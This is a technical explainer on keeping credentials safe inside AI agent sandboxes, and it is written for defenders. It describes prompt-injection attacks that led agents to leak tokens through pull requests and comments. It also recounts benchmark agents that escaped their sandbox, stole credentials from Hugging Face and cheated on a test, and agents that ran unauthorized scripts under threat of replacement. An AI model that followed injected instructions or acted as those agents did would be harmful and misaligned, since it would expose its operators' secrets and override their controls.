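# Protecting credentials in an AI agent's sandbox: exposure, brokered access and short-lived scoped tokens

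## Agents, sandboxes and the credentials they need

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. A program sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool (open a file, run a command, search the web). The program carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Coding agents such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, as do many agents not sold as programming tools. For example, *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) describes a customer support agent that writes and runs database queries to look up an account.

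The model writes its commands as it works, so nobody can review them in advance. One answer is to run them in a sandbox, which is an isolated process, container or virtual machine that should prevent code from harming the host computer. Ubl and Arora, writing for Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes, reported that few people used them on desktop computers because they can cause compatibility problems.

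A sandboxed agent still needs credentials to access things outside the sandbox. A credential, or secret, is any value that proves a right of access, such as a password, a private key, a token, or an API key (an API is the interface through which one program uses another). A developer can put credentials into the sandbox, but according to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code that an agent generates can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment.

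### A task and its credentials

Suppose a company keeps the source code of its billing program in a private repository on GitHub, a service that hosts code. A customer complains that some invoices show the wrong total. A developer pastes the complaint into a bug report and asks a coding agent to find the fault and propose a fix. The task needs four credentials:

- a repository token with read permission, so that the agent can clone the repository, meaning copy it into the sandbox
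- a model API key, which accompanies every call to the language model and tells the provider whom to bill
- a database password, with which the agent looks up the faulty invoices
- a token with write permission, so that the agent can upload its change and open a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before merging it into the program

A single GitHub token can do the work of both the first and the last. This is convenient but not always wise, as later sections explain.

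The task itself is modest. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a very similar agent that may inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but has no authority to put anything into production. The credentials often allow more than the task requires. A database password that gives access to the invoices table may also give access to the customers table, and anyone who holds the model API key can run the model on the company's account for any purpose, not just billing work.

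### The parts of the system and how far to trust them

An agent's work involves five components. The model usually runs on its provider's servers and only produces text. The harness is the program that calls the model and carries out the tool calls the model requests. The sandbox is where the agent's commands run. The host is the machine that runs the sandbox and holds whatever else its owner keeps there. The outside services are GitHub, the database and the model API.

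Ubl and Arora argue that developers can trust the harness as they would any other backend service, because people wrote, reviewed and deployed it in the usual way. The model's output is less trustworthy, because the text a model reads can change what it does next. They consider the code the model writes the hardest part to reason about, since it can do anything its programming language allows. The host's owner therefore has to protect the host from that code, even when the harness is sound.

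An outside service such as GitHub accepts a request with a valid token whether it comes from the harness, a script the agent has just written or a stranger who has obtained the token.

Much depends on where the harness runs because, according to OpenAI's enterprise guide, a harness does not isolate anything by itself; isolation comes from the environment around it. Running the harness in the same sandbox as the agent's commands is convenient for prototypes, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, but it puts the control software and the model's commands inside one boundary. Anthropic began with this arrangement for Managed Agents, its service for hosting long-running agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that untrusted code ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker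 could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic's engineers moved the harness out of the sandbox and made the tokens unreachable from inside it.

In the billing task, moving the harness out of the sandbox also moves the model API key out, because only the harness uses that key. The other credentials are harder to move because the programs that use them run inside the sandbox. Git, the program that clones and uploads code, has to prove that it is allowed access, and so does the program that queries the database.

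### What the different sandboxes isolate

Sandboxes differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of an operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call.

A process sandbox runs a program on the host's kernel and restricts what it can do. The sandbox Anthropic publishes for Claude Code confines commands to listed folders and routes their network traffic through a proxy program that allows connections only to listed domains. A container also gives the program its own view of the file system, running processes and network. But it still uses the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. gVisor's developers, who offer an open-source alternative, describe a program confined either way as "only one system call away from host compromise".

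gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It is a reimplementation of much of Linux that runs as an ordinary program on the host and answers the sandboxed program's system calls itself. When that program asks for its own process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in a table of its own, and the question never reaches the host. To break out, an attacker would have to defeat both gVisor's kernel and the host's, which share no code.

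A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a supervising program called a hypervisor uses processor features to keep the machine separate from the host. gVisor's developers call this the gold standard of isolation, but say it uses a lot of resources because each machine must boot a full operating system and reserve memory. Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine system, reduces this overhead. It can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, according to Anthropic's deployment guide.

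These differences matter for whether code can get out of the sandbox, but they don't protect what a developer has put in it. gVisor's developers say that an attacker who takes over a program inside the sandbox keeps whatever access the sandbox has. A virtual machine that contains a database password protects the developer's laptop very well, but code inside the machine can read the password as easily as before.

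Anthropic has had a similar experience. It uses gVisor for code that runs in its chat product, a process sandbox for Claude Code and a virtual machine for Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that these standard components have been dependable. In the two incidents that taught Anthropic's engineers the most, data left through a path that the rules permitted.

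### Bearer tokens

Anyone who obtains most of the credentials in the billing task can use them, which makes them worth stealing. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard published as RFC 6750, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove anything else, such as control of a cryptographic key. The program places the token in its request, and the server checks only that the token is valid.

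Anyone who copies a bearer token can therefore use it. The original keeps working, so its owner may not notice. Jones and Hardt therefore call preventing token leaks the primary security consideration, and base their more specific advice on it.

API keys and ordinary passwords work the same way. A private key, like the ones programmers use to log in to servers, is slightly different because the program uses it to sign a message and never sends the key itself. But if the key is stored in a file, a thief who copies the file can use the key just as well.

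### Prompt injection

An attacker without access to the sandbox can still reach the credentials inside it through the model, by using prompt injection. Prompt injection is text, usually in material the agent reads, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, from which it predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where programmers can mark a value as data so that the database never runs it as a command. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter uses a system to score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it. Developers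 can train models to resist such sentences, but the model has no built-in line between instruction and data, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix the problem completely.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks by what the attacker can tamper with. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gets text into the user's own input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls only content the agent later retrieves, such as a web page or a document. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, and listed credentials among the data an attacker might extract.

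Anthropic tested the direct form in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent complied in 24. In the billing task, the indirect form could arrive in the customer's complaint or in the README file (the introductory notes) of a library that the billing program uses.

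That result contrasts with Anthropic's other figures. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The gap is probably because the emailed prompt came from the user. Anthropic's engineers observe that when a user types the instruction, a detector has nothing anomalous to catch. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, and low rates on a benchmark are weak evidence of safety against a route that the benchmark does not cover.

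A credential can be at risk even without an attacker. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task. Its engineers note that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause.

### Theft and misuse

An injected agent can harm the company through credential theft or misuse, and a measure that prevents one may have no effect on the other. Theft means copying a credential so that someone can use it outside the agent's session. Misuse means making the agent use its legitimate access for an attacker's purpose, while the credential stays where it is.

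The first risk is theft. Suppose the customer who complained about the invoice is an attacker, and the complaint contains instructions for the agent. The agent follows them, finds the repository token in the sandbox and sends it to a server the attacker controls. After the agent fixes the bug and the session ends, the attacker can still clone the billing program from another computer for as long as the token works.

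Now suppose that the agent cannot read the token, though its requests to GitHub still succeed. This time the complaint contains instructions to copy a few hundred customer records from the database into a pull request on the company's public documentation repository, where the same token also grants write access. The agent does so, and the attacker reads the records on a public web page, even though the credentials stayed where they were.

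In February 2026, Cline, which makes a coding agent, found that someone had used a compromised token to publish an unauthorized version of its command-line program on npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers install software. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), about eight hours passed before the company had replaced the release and revoked the token. The damage was slight because the added code only installed another, legitimate program. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* traces the compromised credentials to a prompt injection in an automated workflow, where an agent built on Claude sorted incoming bug reports, combined with tampering in the company's build system.

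Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrates how an agent can misuse a credential. The researchers connected an agent to a GitHub account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link agents to outside tools and data. They planted a malicious bug report in a public repository and asked the agent to look through the open reports. The agent then read the account's private repositories and published what it found, including the user's salary, in a public pull request. Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks, and the model it tested, Claude 4 Opus, is long out of date. A newer model might well refuse. But every request carried a valid credential and GitHub's software worked as designed, so GitHub had no reason to reject any of them. Security engineers call this general pattern a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into acting for someone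 who lacks the privilege. The user could have stopped the leak, since Claude Desktop, the program that ran the agent, asks by default for confirmation of each tool call, though many users switch to approving everything. Invariant Labs also recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and enforcing a limit of one repository per session.

| | Theft | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Any machine that can reach the service | Only through the agent's session |
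| Time | Until the credential expires or its owner revokes it | While the session runs |
| Range of actions | Everything the credential permits, with any software | What the credential permits, the agent's tools can do and the model goes along with |

Theft gives the attacker more than misuse does in every row of the table, but misuse can still do serious harm. For example, once strangers have read customer records, the exposure can't be undone. Misuse can also turn into theft if the agent's access lets it create new tokens and the attacker gets it to make one.

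Four measures limit the damage. Brokering keeps the real credential outside the sandbox, where a trusted program attaches it to the agent's requests, so code inside has no copy to steal. A narrow scope limits the operations and resources that a thief or a manipulated agent can reach with a token. A short lifetime makes a stolen token expire soon, and binding it to one key, session or machine makes it fail elsewhere. Checks on individual actions compare what the agent is about to do with the task it was given, because, according to OpenAI's enterprise guide, a valid credential does not establish which specific actions anyone has authorized.

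## What a sandbox leaves exposed

The argument for keeping credentials out of a sandbox has three premises: code in the sandbox can read whatever its process can read, an attacker can sometimes choose what that code does, and data can leave the sandbox through some channel, because an agent that could not return anything would be useless. If all three are true, an attacker can sometimes obtain any working credential that a developer has put inside.

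This kind of theft can happen, but how often it does depends on the setup. An agent that reads only its owner's files may run for years without trouble. A developer who could make any one premise false would also be safe from it, so each premise needs testing separately.

### What the agent's code can read

An operating system decides whether a program may open a file mainly by checking which user account the program runs under. It does not check who wrote the program or why. In the billing task, Git has to read the repository token to clone the code. A script the agent has just written runs under the same account, so it can read the token too.

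The rules that a process sandbox adds are often looser for reading than for writing. According to Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox (as of May 2026), commands can by default change files only in the current project folder, but can read the whole computer except for certain denied folders. This default is sensible for preventing damage to the machine, since reading a file does not harm it, but it leaves credentials in readable files exposed, because a thief only needs to read a credential to steal it.

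The same documentation describes gaps that a developer might not expect. The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox. Developers can change a setting to make it stop instead.

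Claude Code has a setting that stops the sandbox from reading files that contain credentials. This works well for credentials that the task does not need, but it would not work for the repository token, because Git runs inside the sandbox and has to read the token. The developer could run Git under another account that the agent's scripts cannot use, but that is a way of moving the credential out of the agent's reach, which a later section covers.

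Hiding credentials also requires knowing where they are.

### Where credentials sit

| Location | How a credential gets there | Why isolating the host does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts) | Developers pass API keys and passwords to programs this way | Programs that start inside the sandbox usually inherit the variables |
| Dotfiles (configuration files whose names begin with a dot) | Command-line tools save logins in the home folder, and many projects keep passwords in a file called .env | The file is inside the sandbox, or the sandbox's rules allow programs to read it |
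| Mounted folders (host folders that also appear inside the sandbox) | The agent needs the project's files, and credentials are among them | The owner has deliberately opened this part of the host |
| Git remote addresses | Someone clones a repository using a web address that contains a token, and Git saves the address in the repository's settings | The settings are part of the copy the agent works on |
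| Process information | Linux keeps a record of each running program, including the environment variables it started with | Programs under the same account in the same sandbox can often read each other's records |
| Logs and command histories | A tool prints a request together with its token, or a user types a password as part of a command | The agent can read logs inside the sandbox, and outsiders may be able to read logs it sends elsewhere |
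| Forwarded SSH sockets (connections to a program on the host that holds login keys) | A developer forwards one so that Git can log in without a copy of the key | Code in the sandbox can ask the host's program to sign with the key |
| Cloud metadata services | The cloud provider gives each machine temporary credentials through an internal network address | Any program that can reach the address can request them, including one in a container |

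Many smaller services have no test version, so developers keep production credentials on their own machines, in .env files that would ideally hold only passwords for test systems.

Credentials also end up in places where nobody meant to put them. A security specialist writing for ironPeak describes a coding assistant that saved the commands its user had approved, including some that contained database passwords and API keys. The assistant kept them in a file in the project folder, and the file ended up in the repository's Git history. Deleting such a file later does not remove it from earlier versions, so an agent that clones the full repository receives the credentials even if its developer has removed all credentials from the environment variables.

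A forwarded SSH socket differs from the other locations because the private key never enters the sandbox. An attacker cannot copy the key but can use it to log in to servers while the connection is open. Other sockets can be more dangerous. Anthropic warns that giving a sandbox access to the socket that controls Docker, a program for running containers, effectively gives it access to the host machine, which the sandbox is supposed to protect.

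### Who decides what the code does

An attacker does not always have to manipulate the model. To test its fix, the billing agent may install dozens of software packages that strangers wrote. Harmful code in any of them would run with the same access as everything else in the sandbox.

Flaws in Claude Code itself once gave attackers another route. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities to Anthropic, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer cloned a repository to review someone's changes, and a settings file in it specified a command for Claude Code to run. Claude Code read the file on startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making the program wait for the answer. A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have helped,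 because the command ran without the model choosing it.

Where the attacker needs the model's cooperation, success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark are low, but they date from spring 2026, and newer models may do better.

But the risk grows with repeated attempts. In the benchmark, a single attempt had a 0.1% chance of success. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 9.5% for 100 attempts and 63% for 1,000. The benchmark's own rate for 100 attempts is somewhat lower, at 5–6%. An attacker who plants instructions in the README of a popular library gets a new attempt whenever another company's agent reads it, without doing any more work.

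However, real attempts are not independent. A text that fails or succeeds against a model once will probably do so again, so an average over many attacks can hide a few that succeed nearly every time.

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, an emailed prompt got Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result does not show how often such attacks succeed in general.

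Anthropic's engineers argue that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. This may be a little generous to the model, since a careful contractor might wonder why a setup procedure sends cloud keys to an unknown recipient. The engineers concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

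After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Agents can also encounter an attacker's text while reviewing code for security. According to the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, instructions scattered through a library's source code could steer Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in their standard automatic modes, when a user asked them to assess the library's security.

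### Ways out of the sandbox

An attacker who can make the agent's code read a password still has to receive it. Cutting off the network would have stopped the phishing exercise, because the prompt relied on sending data to an outside address. According to Anthropic's documentation, network and file restrictions depend on each other, because a manipulated agent could send out login keys if its network access were unrestricted, or tamper with the system to regain network access if its file access were unrestricted.

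But the billing agent has to open a pull request to deliver its work, and it can put a password in that pull request as easily as a bug fix.

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", an attack that relied on this kind of channel. Guan developed it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The researchers tested three agents that ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs in response to repository events such as a new pull request or issue. They put instructions in text that the agents were meant to process, and all three agents disclosed credentials through GitHub itself. The results below come from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

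| Agent | Where the researchers put the instructions | What the agent disclosed | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | A comment on the pull request |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title and comments of an issue | A Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including a GitHub token | A change the agent uploaded to the repository |

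GitHub had given Copilot a network firewall, but the firewall had to let the agent upload code to GitHub. The credentials went out in one of those uploads, so the researchers did not need their own server to receive them.

The attack requires certain conditions. Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, but someone had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot by hand. A stranger usually opens a pull request from a fork, a separate copy of the repository. According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub Actions does not expose secrets to these requests by default, so an outsider could use the pull request route only where a repository's owners had chosen a less cautious setup. In a private repository, only people who already had access could read the agent's comment. These conditions reduce the number of repositories at risk, but the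 channel is still unsafe for an agent that holds secrets and publishes its answers.

All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical (9.4 out of 10 for severity) and disabled one of the agent's tools. Google added more warnings to its model's instructions. Guan told SecurityWeek that neither change addressed the cause, because the agents still had broad powers and credentials in the same environment where they read strangers' text. Guan thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, but did not try to fully bypass the fix. GitHub called its case a known architectural limitation. In March it had published plans for a firewall on outgoing traffic from Actions and for more narrowly scoped secrets.

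Even if the sandbox has no network connection and only trusted colleagues see the agent's work, the harness still sends the output of each command to the model's provider so that the model can generate its next action. If a command prints a password, the password becomes part of a prompt and leaves the company.

According to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026 to test what can happen to secrets in prompts. The prompts contained unique web addresses and canary credentials, fake credentials that alert their owner when someone tries to use them. Outsiders visited the addresses and used the credentials for Amazon's cloud. Dragos reported evidence that attackers had compromised some providers, and that companies selling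 model access through online marketplaces had looked at customers' prompts without authorization.

A company that deals directly with a careful provider probably faces less risk than one that buys from the cheapest marketplace seller. But even then, the password is on someone else's computers, and the company has to trust the provider to store and handle it safely.

Most agents also need some network access, if only to download packages. Developers often limit it with an egress allowlist, which names the outside destinations the sandbox may contact. Anthropic warns that stolen data can leave through a broad allowed domain such as GitHub's, and a later section describes a leak through an allowed domain.

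### When the harness shares the container

The Copilot case also shows the risk of running the harness next to code that the model writes. GitHub's software removed sensitive environment variables before it ran the agent's commands, but the program that started those commands kept the full set. Techzine reports that the commands could read those variables through the machine's process information.

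Running the harness in the container also puts its credentials there, such as the model API key in the billing task. An attacker who controls one of the agent's scripts may be able to steal them. The first version of Anthropic's Managed Agents had this weakness. If the harness runs on a separate machine, the scripts cannot inspect its files or process information.

One argument for keeping the harness inside the sandbox is that it avoids giving an outside program the power to exempt commands from it. Anthropic's first version of Cowork had no such program. It ran the whole agent loop in a virtual machine, while the user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. In Claude Code, a privileged program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can lead that program to run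 a command unprotected.

Anthropic's engineers later moved Cowork's loop out of the virtual machine because any failure during its startup made the product unusable. They report that the move had little effect on security, since the code Claude wrote still ran inside the machine. A harness outside the sandbox therefore protects its own credentials well, but developers also have to prevent the model from making the harness run commands on the host.

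### Leaks without an attacker

A credential may leak even if the second premise is false. A coding agent that cannot find something it needs will often search for it, and it can easily come across credentials.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read entire configuration files over 10 sessions and leaked production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. The assistant's output acknowledged the leak, although a model's account of its own actions is not always reliable. The leak required no malice, because an agent that opens a whole file to find one setting also reads any passwords in it and sends them to the model's provider with the rest of the file.

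Pressure to finish can have a similar effect. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a study by AE Studio, an AI company, of coding agents whose tasks had stalled. The agents gave up secret keys when other agents offered to help, and they ran untrusted scripts about twice as often when told that failure would lead to their replacement. The agents offering help played the part of an attacker, and they only had to offer a way to complete the task, without disguising their instructions as data.

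The most serious case so far involved agents that went looking for credentials. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human told them to. They were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers, and OpenAI's first statement on the incident (2026) called them "hyperfocused" on a solution. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group.

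The agents began with credentials that other people had exposed. One found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Agents also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read information from the remaining two.

They then took credentials from Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process datasets uploaded by users. According to OpenAI's technical report, these came from several places in the table above, including a process's environment variables and the cloud metadata service. The agents also used the tokens that identified a worker's software to Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. By July 12 they had credentials for databases, code repositories, messaging and cloud services across four regions. Less than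 13 hours after first running code in a single container, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before anyone had connected the intrusion to OpenAI. It describes an intruder that collected cloud and cluster credentials over a weekend and reached several internal systems. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Its staff revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines, and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. They also advised users to replace their access tokens.

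The workers had the same weakness as an AI agent's sandbox. They processed files from strangers in an environment where production credentials were available. Once the intruders could run code there, they did not have to guess a password.

Many of OpenAI's own sandboxes also contained a shared login to an internal service that supplied software packages. The login was meant for fetching packages, but it also let agents write files that other agents could read. Agents that were supposed to work separately used it to leave messages for one another, at first without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed the login from new workloads on July 5 and 6, a few days before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

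For this test, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and most of the activity came from an internal prototype trained to be very persistent. In a later test, ChatGPT's instructions and harness reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A billing agent with normal safeguards is therefore much less likely to behave like this. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and not everyone who runs them will add the same safeguards.

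Some agents read the messages about Hugging Face, judged the activity unethical and refused to join in. Others had doubts but continued after another agent told them to go ahead. Some of the credentials the agents stole were of limited use. OpenAI describes one agent that obtained a worker's temporary credentials and tried to read secrets elsewhere in the cluster. The system rejected the requests because those credentials gave access only to information about that worker and the machine it ran on.

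## Guarding a secret that stays inside the sandbox

Many developers leave credentials in the sandbox and try to guard them there by making files read-only, forbidding the agent to open certain paths, stripping environment variables, or scanning what the agent writes. Each of these measures blocks something, but they often don't prevent the credentials from being stolen.

### Read-only mounts

If a developer mounts a host folder read-only, the kernel stops programs in the sandbox from creating, changing or deleting files in it, but still lets them read those files.

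Suppose the billing program's folder contains a .env file with the database password, and the developer mounts the folder read-only. If an injected agent tries to delete the file or replace the password, it gets an error. But it can print the file, or copy it to a temporary folder and send the copy elsewhere. It can also use the password to log in to the database and delete every invoice, because the read-only mount doesn't affect what the database allows.

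A read-only mount protects the source code from the agent, whereas a read-only credential limits what anyone can do to the database. If the password belongs to a database account that can only look things up, nobody can use it to delete invoices, even if the .env file is writable. An attacker could still steal the password and read the invoices.

A manipulated agent could alter a script that a developer later runs outside the sandbox, so the source code is worth protecting. For agents that have to write files, Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* suggests two other kinds of mount. An overlay saves the agent's changes in a separate layer, where a developer can inspect them before accepting them. A tmpfs is an in-memory folder that disappears when the container stops, along with any copies of credentials in it. But the agent can still read the original files through an overlay, and an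 attacker may already have the credentials by the time the tmpfs disappears.

The same guide warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials. It lists ten kinds of file to remove or clean before mounting the folder, including .env files, saved Git passwords, cloud logins and private keys, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. Keeping the .env file out of the sandbox does prevent theft of the password in it.

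### Denying access to a path

A developer can also forbid the agent to read particular files. How much this achieves depends on which program enforces the rule.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission rules for its built-in file tools also cover file commands that the program recognizes, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. The sandbox's rules cover the script but not the built-in tools, so a developer who wants to keep Claude away from a file needs both sets of rules.

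Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a configuration that uses both. Magpie is an open-source framework for agents that handle unpublished security reports. Its sandbox hides the user's whole home folder and makes only the necessary parts readable again. This is safer than hiding credential files one by one, since Claude Code has no built-in list of them and a developer can easily forget one. On Linux, a command that looks for a hidden file gets the same error as if the file did not exist.

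Magpie's developers say their setup does not protect a secret inside the project folder, such as a password in a .env file. They also describe rules that block commands by name as only advisory, because the same program can run in a form that the rule does not match. Such rules catch careless injections, but the developers rely on the network allowlist to stop data from leaving.

Claude Code lets developers exempt programs that do not work inside the sandbox. An exempt program runs with the user's full access, including access to the hidden files. Anthropic warns that if such a program takes its instructions from a file in the project folder, Claude can write that file and then run the program outside the sandbox.

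### Hiding paths under empty folders

GitHub faced a similar problem with Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents in GitHub Actions. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools that are already on the machine. Installing them again in a separate container would duplicate work and require the firewall to allow more destinations.

GitHub's *Under the hood* explains how its engineers share the machine's files instead:

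1. They mount the machine's entire file system read-only inside the agent's container.
2. They place empty tmpfs folders over selected paths, so that a program looking there finds nothing.
3. They start the agent in a chroot jail, which makes the mounted file system look like the whole computer.

The read-only mount prevents the agent from changing the machine's files, and the empty folders hide the secrets. The agent can still read every path that the engineers did not hide, so this method has the same weakness as a list of forbidden files. GitHub keeps the most important credentials in separate containers instead.

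### Symbolic links

Any rule about paths has to account for symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another path. A lecture on agent permissions from UT Austin gives the example of an agent that may read only the folder /repo and requests /repo/exports/latest, a symbolic link to /private/payroll. If the system checked only the requested path, it would approve the request and give the agent the payroll file. The system should follow the link before checking whether the file is inside the permitted folder.

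Claude Code once had a flaw of this kind. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), versions before 2.1.7 did not strictly enforce deny rules when Claude reached a file through a symbolic link. Claude could therefore read a file the user had forbidden if a link to it was available. Git repositories can contain symbolic links, so a stranger's repository might have supplied one.

Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Claude Code now checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either one matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do. When a tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same file, in case someone has changed the link since the check.

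Following links does not help if another file contains a copy of the secret. For example, a rule that blocks .env will not block a log that contains the same password.

### Scrubbing the environment

Rules that restrict file paths do not remove environment variables. If a developer set an API key in a shell startup file years ago, the agent's commands will still inherit it.

Scrubbing means removing such variables before a command starts. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes a setting that does this for Claude Code. The main program keeps its credentials so that it can call the model, but its commands, local MCP servers and other child programs start without them. On Linux, the setting also stops shell commands from seeing the host's other processes, so they cannot recover the variables from the parent program as Copilot's commands could. This also breaks commands that list or stop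 the host's processes.

Users usually have to turn this setting on themselves. Anthropic's GitHub Action turns it on automatically when its owner lets people without write access trigger the agent, which is when a stranger's text is most likely to reach the agent.

Scrubbing also requires the software to recognize which variables are secret. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a filter in its coding agent, Codex, that looks for variable names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. This filter would miss DATABASE_URL, a variable in which developers often store a database's address and password together. Codex also lets developers list the variables to keep and drops all others, so it doesn't have to identify secrets by name.

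In the billing task, scrubbing works well for the model API key but not for the database password. The agent cannot look up the invoices without the password, but if the developer leaves it in place, any script can read it.

### Secrets that exist only during setup

A developer can sometimes avoid this dilemma by removing the secret before the agent starts. Codex does this when it runs in OpenAI's cloud. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a setup script first installs whatever the project needs, and only this script can use the secrets the developer configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent. Ordinary environment variables remain available for the whole task, so a password entered as a variable instead of a secret gets no protection.

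Network access changes at the same point. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts have full internet access, but the agent has none unless the developer allows it. In the default configuration, an agent compromised by prompt injection therefore has neither the secret nor a direct way to send it out.

OpenAI removes the secret from the environment, but a setup script may have saved a copy somewhere else. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user describes needing a GitHub token during setup to download private code libraries. The user's script puts the token in Git's configuration file, where the agent can read it unless the script deletes the entry afterwards.

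Such a copy could last for hours, because OpenAI saves the state of the container after setup and reuses it for up to 12 hours so that later tasks start faster. On business plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the saved container, so a token that one developer's script leaves behind could be available to an agent working for a colleague. OpenAI discards the saved container when someone changes the environment's secrets, but a script that wrote the old token to a file will write the new one to the same file.

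Removing the secrets after setup also does not protect them from a malicious package, because its code may run during installation, when both the secrets and the internet are available.

Separation in time works for tasks that need a credential only at the beginning, such as downloading private libraries, but not for an agent that has to query a live database, call a paid service or test a program against a real account. One user in *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, another forum discussion, had worried that an application could not run fully in Codex's cloud without its API secrets. The user now has the cloud agent write the code but locally runs the integration tests, which check that the application works with outside services. This seems sensible, although the agent has to finish its work without seeing the test results.

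### Scanning the output

When the agent needs a secret throughout the task, a developer can try to stop the secret from leaving the sandbox. A secret scanner searches the agent's output for known values or for text that looks like a credential, such as a string that starts with the fixed prefix some providers put on their keys. GitHub's Agentic Workflows holds back the agent's comments and pull requests until the agent has finished, then runs several checks on them, including one that removes secrets. Dotenvx's *Redact environment variable secrets in Claude Code* describes a simpler tool that gives Claude the real values and replaces any that Claude prints with "REDACTED".

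Scanning works well against accidental leaks. If an agent copies a whole configuration file into a comment, the passwords in it appear unchanged, so a scanner that knows their values will find them.

Scanning works less well against an attacker, who can ask for the secret in another form. Base64, for example, is a common way to write data using only letters, digits and a few symbols. A password in Base64 looks nothing like the original, but anyone can convert it back immediately. A model can also describe a password in words or reveal it a little at a time. A scanner can decode the most common formats before searching, but it cannot anticipate every possible description, and looser rules flag more harmless text.

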